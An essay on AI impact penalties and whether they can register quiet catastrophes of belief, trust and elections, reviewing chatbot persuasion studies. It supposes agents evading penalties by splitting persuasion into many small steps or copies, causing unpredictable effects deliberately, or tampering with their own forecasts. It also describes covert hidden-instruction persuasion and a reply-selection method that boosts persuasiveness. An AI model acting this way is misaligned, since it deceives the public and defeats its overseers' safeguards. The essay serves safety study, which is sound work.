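# Catastrophes of persuasion, information and institutions, and whether AI impact measures can register them

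## Impact measures and the disasters they are meant to prevent

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent's action changes the world, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward as a penalty, which they hope will keep a capable agent from causing disasters without their having to tell it everything that people value. The idea took shape in the mid-2010s, and its standard examples are physical, such as a robot knocking over a vase or a machine turning the planet into paperclips. But some disasters involve very little physical change, such as when a population comes to believe something false, people stop trusting one another, or an election goes wrong while its rules stay the same. It is far from obvious that an impact penalty would register these disasters, and whether it does depends on what it measures.

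### What a reward leaves out

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. The program is called the *agent*. At each moment the world is in some *state*, a full description of how things stand. The agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent looks for the way of acting that brings the most reward over time.

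An agent that maximizes a reward has no incentive to protect anything the reward omits. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a reward into two parts. One part concerns the task, and designers can usually get it roughly right because the task is their focus. The other concerns how the agent should treat its surroundings while it works, and it would have to cover everything that could go wrong. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands in its way.

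Such omissions do little harm when the agent is weak. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine three instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak system would improve the factory, sort the messages, and look for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful one could satisfy the instructions as written, without any malice, by seizing the Earth's resources for paperclip production, shutting down the internet, or killing the patient and destroying all her cells, including the cancerous ones.

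Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They state conditions under which an agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends towards catastrophe once it is capable enough, while random behaviour stays safe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is dangerous only if it is competent, because an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

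Designers can correct a faulty reward, but the correction may come too late to prevent damage. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. The equipment remains broken even though the designers fix the mistake immediately.

### Reward minus penalty

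Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the remedy in a form that most later proposals share:

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's score on its task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. The agent maximizes U instead of u. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u at a level the agent can get close to without extreme measures, but they don't cap R. If u could grow forever, enough paperclips would outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

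A penalty on irreversible change is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the robot and the vase with an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a ban would rule out both. Under a penalty, the robot avoids the vase because walking through it would save only a second or two, while the other agent still breaks the eggs because doing so earns the whole task reward.

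To compute R, designers need a *baseline*, the course of events with which they compare the agent's action. The state of the world on the day the agent started is a poor choice, because the world changes by itself. In a toy sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that tries to keep everything as it was has a reason to take the dish away before a customer eats it. The usual baseline is therefore what would happen if the agent did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein take "nothing" to mean that nobody ever switched the agent on. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with what would happen if the agent skipped just that action. Neither version is safe everywhere. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will crash the car.

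In an invented example, u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores zero on both u and R. A useful plan earns u = 0.8 with an impact of R = 2, and a catastrophic plan earns u = 1 with R = 100. At μ = 0.1, the useful plan scores 0.6 after the penalty and the catastrophic plan scores −9, so the agent chooses the useful plan. Any μ between about 0.002 and 0.4 leads to the same choice. This wide margin suggests starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent begins to do useful work, a cautious procedure that Turner and colleagues also mention.

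If the catastrophic plan instead has an impact of 2, the same as the useful plan, it nets 1 − 2μ against the useful plan's 0.8 − 2μ. The agent then chooses the catastrophic plan unless μ is large enough to stop it from acting at all. The method works only if catastrophes score higher on R than the ordinary work people want from the agent.

### Why "change little" might be enough

The approach is attractive because R might be *value-agnostic*, that is, defined without information about what people care about. The alternative is to write safety into the goal clause by clause. In Armstrong and Levinstein's sketch of this, the designer forbids killing, then imprisonment, then loss of happiness or liberty, and the list grows with the agent's power. Marklund and colleagues similarly prove that, under their conditions, a safe goal must contain an impractically large amount of information about the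 designer's preferences.

The best argument that a penalty containing none of this information could do better is that the world already contains much of it. People have long arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a rule against disturbing those surroundings protects much of what they want without anyone having to write it down. Lindner and colleagues call a penalty on large changes a coarse approximation of the missing part of the reward. The theorem may also not apply to such a penalty. It assumes that the agent's goal depends on the environment only through the designer's preferences, but a penalty measured from a baseline depends on the environment directly.

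The penalty also need only prevent catastrophes, not minor damage such as a broken vase. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this distinction exact with two reference points. The first is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in some arbitrary configuration. Breaking a vase leaves value just below the first point, while a catastrophe brings it a long way towards the second and so undoes what past human effort achieved. Neither point is defined in terms of matter or energy, so an agent that persuaded a society to abandon its working institutions could cause as large a loss of value as one that flattened buildings.

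On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described work on impact measures as "minimalistic value alignment", in which an agent might fail to do exactly what people want but still avoid the worst outcomes. DeepMind Safety Research's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* similarly suggests that keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than guaranteeing that it learns that goal.

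Krakovna nevertheless doubts that a measure can be both value-agnostic and useful. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had compared a butterfly whose wingbeat may change all the weather on Earth a year later with an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. People would blame only the agent, but both change the atmosphere, and it is hard to see what separates them except that people care about the city. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat a similar puzzle about orbits. An agent's actions might nudge the Earth very slightly, and over a billion years this could shift the planets so much that killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already acknowledged that side effects are a proxy for harm to others, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everybody likes.

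These examples weaken the case for the purest version of the idea, in which designers count all change without deciding which changes matter. They don't settle how much information about values a workable measure needs. Krakovna thinks designers could include some by choosing what to count or how to weight it, and that a separate low-impact term would still make the agent's reward easier for people to inspect.

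### Two families of measure

*State-based measures* compare descriptions of the world. In one version, the designer picks a very large number of quantities in the description, called features, and penalizes the agent for changing them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions more, so that any grab for power would change some of them. Another version, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes the agent for making states unreachable. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

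*Power-based measures* look at the agent's own ability to achieve various goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of extra goals besides its task and measure how much reward it could obtain for each from its current state, a quantity they call attainable utility. They penalize actions that raise these quantities as well as actions that lower them, partly so that the agent has less reason to avoid being switched off. The extra goals can be random, and in their experiments five were enough to produce careful behaviour, apparently because a broken machine or a blocked path interferes with almost any goal.

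At the end of 2026, impact measures remain mostly a theoretical proposal. Krakovna's and Turner's groups tested them in gridworlds, simulated rooms a few squares across in which the agent pushes a crate or finds a vase on a conveyor belt. About four-fifths of the posts on the forum index *Impact Regularization* date from 2018 to 2021, when interest peaked. One practical obstacle, noted in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), is that existing measures need a state the agent can observe, while advanced agents work in settings that nobody can observe in full.

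The problem has become more pressing. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a curated set of coding tasks, leading agents completed about 95% of the tasks but only 37% without unintended harm. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found harmful side effects in agents that operate a computer for a user, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, but they reintroduce human values by replacing the random goals with a panel of overseers that score each action on safety and other criteria. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) departs further from the original plan by having the agent track people's power instead of its own.

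### A town with one bridge

The examples of vases, crates and paperclip factories all involve moving physical objects, which leaves open whether either family of impact measures can register a disaster caused by words. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss an election in which an AI cooks breakfast for a capricious voter. Partly because of the apricots, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice narrowly wins. They argue that this should *not* count as high impact, since any small event could have swung so close a race and nobody could have predicted the effect. That seems right here, but it doesn't settle the case of an agent that sends out messages and can predict quite well what people will believe afterwards.

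We can compare the measures using one invented example. An AI delivery assistant works for a town of 10,000 people with one bridge. It carries parcels across the bridge and sends messages to residents as part of its normal work. Its reward depends only on deliveries, not on the bridge or what anyone believes. Two false claims, F and G, are circulating in the town. At the start, 10% of residents believe F and 60% believe G. In this example, the town fares badly when most residents believe either claim. The assistant has four options.

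| Action | The bridge | Belief in F (false) | Belief in G (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | stands | 10% | 60% |
| Break the bridge | destroyed | 10% | 60% |
| Mislead | stands | 60% | 60% |
| Inform | stands | 10% | 10% |

Waiting is the baseline. Breaking the bridge is the sort of damage that impact measures were first developed to prevent, and any respectable measure should penalize it. Misleading and informing both consist of ordinary messages, leave the bridge and everything else in town physically unchanged, and change the share of people who believe one claim by 50 percentage points, or 5,000 people. Misleading gives the town a second false majority belief, while informing removes the one it already had. A good measure would penalize misleading heavily and would not penalize informing.

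## What it means for a catastrophe to have a small physical footprint

The physical footprint of an action or event is how much change in matter, energy, bodies and property it involves. Demolishing a bridge has a large footprint, while sending a text message has a tiny one. The footprint includes only change at the scale of bodies and buildings, because at the scale of molecules even a text message may eventually change the weather.

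A low-footprint catastrophe is an event that is disastrous for people but has no larger a physical footprint than ordinary harmless activity, at least until the damage is done. The footprint may grow later, because people act on what they believe, so a false belief usually has physical consequences eventually. The event still counts as a low-footprint catastrophe if people had already lost something they couldn't get back when those consequences arrived.

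Discussions of such disasters often confuse three cases. In a *triggered catastrophe*, a small cause has a physically enormous outcome, as when a false alarm starts a war. In a *quiet catastrophe*, the cause and the outcome are both physically small, as when a society comes to hold false beliefs that it can no longer correct. In a *cumulative catastrophe*, many individually harmless contributions add up to a disaster. Only the quiet catastrophe fits the definition without qualification, since a war has a huge footprint as soon as the damage starts, and small contributions can add up to physical ruin as easily as to mass delusion. Impact measures also fail on the three cases for different reasons, so fixing a measure for one case may not help with the others.

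### Small cause, huge outcome: the alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then several more. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the final count was five, and the cause was probably sunlight that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected into a Soviet satellite's infrared sensors. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false because he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable.

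Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" whatever Petrov did, contrary to the popular story that he saved the world. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all ranked above his bunker. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, as other alarms did with some regularity. At worst, the leadership would have issued a *preliminary command*, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. It would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Chatham House gives Petrov more credit for calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, but that command was still several steps short of war.

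The alarm therefore came less close to causing a war than its reputation suggests, but it still shows how a small physical event could trigger a catastrophe. Its physical cause was light on clouds and a signal in a computer, and the feared outcome was the destruction of cities. An impact measure that counts physical change would register a nuclear war, because the war would alter nearly any feature a designer could list, but connecting the signal to the war in advance is hard.

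The size of the penalty can depend on how far the AI system's forecast extends. In an invented example, an ordinary errand has a footprint of 1 and a nuclear war has a footprint of one billion. If the system sends a message that raises the chance of war by one in a million, the expected footprint is about 1,000, and a penalty on expected change would strongly discourage sending it. But if the system's forecast ends with an officer reading the message, the expected footprint is only about 1. The system calculates the penalty from its own forecasts, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if it modified the part of itself that makes those forecasts.

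Estimates of risk can be too high as well as too low. The risk in 1983 depended on Soviet launch procedures, which, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union had never tried to explain to the United States. An outsider who assumed that the Soviets would fire on a warning alone would have greatly overestimated the risk. The risk can also change. Since 2020 Russia has reserved the right, in its doctrine, to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data about a missile launch, though Podvig cautions that this isn't necessarily its preferred option.

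No impact measure can require an agent to foresee every effect of its actions. A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines an agent that leaves a vase intact, after which a person hits their head on it. To know the full impact of leaving the vase intact, the agent would have to follow the consequences forever. People hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. Krakovna warns in the same discussion that applying this rule to an agent might give it a reason to cause unpredictable effects deliberately, since it would not be penalized for them. Designers could limit the agent's ability to model consequences, but that would also make it less useful.

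### Small from start to finish: the false report of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. in Washington on 23 April 2013, a message on the Associated Press's Twitter account said that there had been two explosions at the White House and that the president was injured. Both claims were false. Hackers had taken over the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reported that the Dow Jones index fell 143.5 points, or 0.98%, and that the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value during a three-minute plunge. WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* put the loss at $121 billion.

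The recovery was almost as quick. The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12 p.m., and the Dow was firmly back in positive territory by 1:45, according to WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013). It is unclear how far people's beliefs caused the fall. Some traders blamed automatic trading, and *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* cautions that the speed of the event and the secrecy of trading algorithms make such causal claims difficult.

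This event had a small footprint, but it was not a catastrophe. The companies in the index owned the same factories at 1:45 as they had at 1:06. Some people who sold at the bottom lost money, but mostly to the people who bought from them. For Marklund and colleagues, a catastrophe undoes much of what past human effort achieved, and half an hour of wrong prices falls far short of that.

The fall ended quickly because people had working ways to correct the false report. The news agency had other channels, the White House spokesman could say that the president was fine, and anyone nearby could look at the building. If the public had trusted none of these sources, a physically identical message might have caused the same three-minute fall, but prices would have had much less reason to recover. A quiet catastrophe therefore lies less in the false belief than in the loss of the means to correct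 it. Turner made a similar distinction in an online discussion of what impact measures should achieve, arguing that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve their goals, whereas people can recover from lesser harms.

People can also correct a belief too late to undo what they did because of it. Podvig recounts that in January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar unit ran a training program without telling headquarters. The system reported a missile attack from China, and a command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. If anyone had fired before then, discovering the mistake would not have undone the damage. A bank run can ruin a bank even after depositors learn that the rumour was false, and a court that convicts someone on faulty records cannot give back the years in prison. So an event that reverses in minutes is not a catastrophe if its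 consequences reverse too.

A state-based measure would register a large change from the 2013 report if it read the S&P 500 at the bottom of the fall, but almost none if it read only the closing price. Armstrong and Levinstein's suggested features include the closing numbers of a stock exchange, which would give the better answer here because no lasting harm occurred. But closing prices could also barely change on the day a population lost its ability to check what it is told. To register that loss, a measure needs features that track what people believe and whether they can find out that they are wrong.

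Physically small changes that matter to people won't stand out by themselves. Krakovna expects a value-agnostic measure in the real world to respond mostly to things nobody cares about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. Giving the agent a coarser view of the world would filter these out, but it might also hide things that matter, such as poisonous gas in a room, to use her example. Beliefs could be missed in the same way, because they are physically present in people's brains but a coarse description of the world can easily leave them out.

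Whether a small change counts as a disaster also depends on what people value. In the online discussion with Turner, a critic imagined people who cared above all about human superiority at the board game Go. For them, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe with almost no footprint. Turner answered that a low-impact program could win while leaving people able to win again later, for instance by switching it off, and that people don't have goals that a single defeat ruins forever. His answer seems right about Go but is less reassuring about beliefs, because a deceived population may keep every physical means of changing course and never see a reason to use them.

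### Many small contributions

Suppose the delivery assistant in the town of 10,000 people finds a message that supports the false claim F, wins one extra delivery worth 1 point, and persuades 10 residents. With a penalty of 0.05 points for each person persuaded, the assistant loses 0.5 points and gains 1, so it sends the message. If it sends 500 such messages, each persuading 10 new people, belief in F rises from 10% to 60%. The penalties total 250 points, but the deliveries are worth 500. The assistant would never send a single message that persuaded all 5,000 people for one delivery, because the penalty would be 250 points and the delivery is worth only 1.

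Penalizing each step is therefore not enough, and the designer also has to limit the assistant's total impact across all steps. Even that fails if the town uses 50 copies of the assistant, each of which persuades 100 people and stays within its own limit. The limit would have to apply to the copies' combined impact.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this potential. The researchers could seldom observe what users went on to believe or do, so the figure is not a count of people deceived. Scattered errors also needn't push a population in any one direction, but the researchers argue that such episodes compound in an individual's life,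 because someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it.

Adding up small effects can also give the wrong total. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and acceptable, but together they may make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. Repetition can make a claim more credible, and a later reply can undo an earlier one, so the effect of a hundred replies isn't a hundred times the effect of one. It is also hard to establish what would have happened without the assistant. If a user becomes isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Many accumulated changes are also good, as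 when someone gradually learns a subject.

Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated part of the problem. They acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They call this only a patch, and another example in their paper shows its limits. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid, and each is built to optimize only for the case in which the other is switched off. Each counts as low-impact on that assumption, but together they deflect the asteroid. The designers want that result, but mutual indifference doesn't guarantee that a combined effect will be small or welcome.

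Turner had asked critics for a terrible scenario with low objective (value-agnostic) impact, and had yet to see one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with the deeper objection that the world may simply "drift off the rails" over months or years. In this scenario, AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated. People understand it less and less and have to rely on AI to get anywhere, so they give up the ability to choose where they are going.

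The objection compares the catastrophe with what people want from AI. Christiano hopes that AI will help to negotiate and enforce agreements, improve institutions and build safer AI, all of which would change the world a great deal. He then asks in what sense the terrible outcome involves *more* objective impact than this intended work. If it doesn't, no penalty weight can block the outcome while allowing the work. He grants that low impact would be useful in a world that could transform itself rapidly with AI but had decided not to, though he thinks the world is unlikely to reach that situation.

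*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a forerunner. In 2002, he described how evolutionary development might slowly erode humanity's potential or even its core values. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. A forecast of the final event would come too late to prevent the weakening, and measuring each disruption separately would miss the danger they pose together.

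The best reply to Christiano is Turner's argument that impact limits could slow drift. If each agent can change the world only a little, and a good measure keeps the agents' combined effect within the sum of their individual budgets, people have more time to notice where they are heading. Turner also hoped that low-impact methods would let people build AI systems that answer technical questions to help with the remaining problems, but conceded that using the answers would not, on a naive view, be low impact.

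This reply works best when there are few agents. A million agents that may each persuade 10 people could together persuade 10 million, so somebody would have to cap the total and divide it among developers who have reasons to want a larger share. A cap would also slow improvements to institutions that might prevent the drift. Turner's proposal could provide valuable time, but it leaves unanswered Christiano's question of how to tell the drift from the progress.

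### Does every catastrophe become physical in the end?

A sceptic may reply that false beliefs matter because they lead to wars, famines and untreated disease, so a measure of physical change that looks far enough ahead should register every disaster worth worrying about. This is true of many disasters. A quiet catastrophe with a foreseeable physical ending is also a triggered one, and the measure needs a good forecast more than new features.

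But the agent must have the forecast when it chooses. If a deception would lead to a famine ten years later, the prospect of famine can deter the agent only if it can predict how other people's decisions over those ten years would lead there. The more of those decisions the outcome depends on, the more it resembles the unpredictable effects that impact measures are designed to ignore.

The size of the physical result can also be a poor guide to the harm. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, or that degraded scrubland is a forest full of endangered species. The person is equally deceived in both cases, but if the decision follows the belief, the first falsehood helps to get the land cleared and the second helps to keep it unchanged.

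Some losses might never cause physical damage. In the discussion with Turner, another participant raised the possibility of extreme suffering inside computer simulations, and Turner agreed that impact measures do nothing to prevent it. A more ordinary example is people who live in peace and comfort under a government they would have rejected if they had known the truth, a deception that may last for the rest of their lives.

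## Shifting beliefs at scale

A quiet catastrophe requires a great many people to change their beliefs, and researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems can cause such changes. In experiments, a short conversation with a chatbot changes minds more than a campaign advertisement or a conversation with an expert human persuader does. The effects in everyday use have so far been much smaller, but small effects can still matter if they reach most of a population and all shift beliefs in the same direction.

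### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. In the average condition, final agreement was 9.4 points higher than among people who had no persuasive conversation, which doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

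Support for a candidate in a high-profile election shifts less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada in the week before the April 2025 federal election and in Poland, with over 2,100 people, in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. Science in Poland reported effects about three times as large in both countries.

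The same experiments recorded how people said they would vote. In Canada, those who had talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who had talked to one supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. This difference overstates what one campaign could gain, because it compares two opposed chatbots. Carney gained 5.0 points when the same people were compared before and after the conversation. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so according to Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

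Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. Compared with a chat about something non-political, AI raised agreement by about 13 points, random members of the public by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters, four of whom had been world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

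The AI's advantage extended to behaviour, at least when little money was at stake. Participants in the last experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of this wore off. When 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

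*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models persuaded the most and xAI's Grok the least.

### More claims, less accuracy

There is little evidence for the common fear that AI will study each person and find the argument that works on them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the model about the participant, or training it on personal data, increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They saw no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation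 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

Model size mattered more than personal data. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, evidently because OpenAI had given them different *post-training*, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

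Outsiders can also use post-training to build a persuasive AI system without a large company's resources. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of a version of GPT-4o.

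The successful methods all produced many factual claims. The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. When Lin and colleagues barred their chatbots from using facts, their persuasive effect dropped by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

The 2026 experiments tested this explanation by making the AI's replies shorter and slower. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Shorter and slower messages may differ in other ways, so the test doesn't prove that the number of claims fully explains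 the AI's advantage. But across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely.

The AI tended to be less accurate when it made more claims. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of its claims were accurate overall. Instructing the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive raised agreement by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

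The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, who worked on both sets of 2025 experiments, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). But they aren't much less compelling either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

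In the invented town with one bridge, misleading residents changes their beliefs as much as informing them does, and real chatbots come close to this symmetry. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened the misleading arguments. Designers can therefore restrain a model that would otherwise mislead, if the people who control its instructions want to.

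### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers pay participants to discuss politics, which skips the hardest step of getting people into such a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant resembling the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

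For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also translated these effects into votes on a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month. On this measure, the covert campaign shifted 1% of people in the intended direction and the open conversation shifted 21%. The 1% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6% to 3.7%, and even the campaign's effect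 on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero.

The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen a topic with links to work, money and AI. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to the platform. By the end, 40% had still never seen it mentioned.

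The message was also weak when people did receive it. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Adjusting for the people who never received the message only doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068.

Timing accounts for part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's effects did in 2025, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month, making it four times the covert effect instead of ten.

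Users in the covert group partly noticed, rating the assistant as slightly more biased and being less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the others, so an observer who counted only physical activity could hardly have told the groups apart.

### How a shift nobody notices can decide a vote

In a hypothetical referendum, one million voters each hold an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes yes. The opinions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and 49% of people would vote yes without any AI. Everyone then uses the same assistant, which moves each voter towards yes by 0.034 standard deviations, the effect that Velez and colleagues measured.

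That is a move of 0.034 × 25 = 0.85 points. Nobody would notice such a change in themselves, and it doesn't change most votes. But about 13,600 people were less than 0.85 points below the line, and they switch to yes. The share voting yes is Φ(−0.025 + d), where d is the shift in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. The share rises from 49.0% at d = 0 to 50.4% at d = 0.034, so yes wins.

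The result depends on the assumptions that the assistant reaches the whole electorate, pushes everyone the same way and faces no opposition, that its full effect lasts until polling day, that many voters are near the middle, and that people vote as their opinions suggest. Each row below the second changes one of these assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Situation | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 49.0% |
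| All the assumptions hold | 50.4% |
| Only 30% of voters use the assistant | 49.4% |
| The assistant pushes a random half of voters towards no | 49.0% |
| 14% of the effect is left on polling day | 49.2% |
| A quarter as many voters are near the middle | 49.3% |

Yes loses if any one assumption fails this badly. The 14% is the share of the AI's effect that remained after five to ten months in the 2026 experiments. Even if all the assumptions hold, the assistant can only reverse a result that is within about 1.4 points of 50%. Velez and colleagues also conclude that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

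The shift can be measured only across many voters. In this example, comparing a random 10,000 people who use the assistant with 10,000 who don't would normally give an error of about 0.35 points, so a difference of 0.85 points would stand out. An agent with access to opinion polls could also predict the effect in advance, whereas nobody could have foreseen that the breakfast of Armstrong and Levinstein's voter would swing an election.

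### From a lost vote to a catastrophe

A wrong result in one referendum is usually not a catastrophe, because voters can reverse it. It becomes one if the result prevents them from reversing it, for example by ending free elections, or if the same persuasion sways every later vote. To sway every later vote, persuasion would have to reach most people, keep working, push them in one direction, and meet little resistance.

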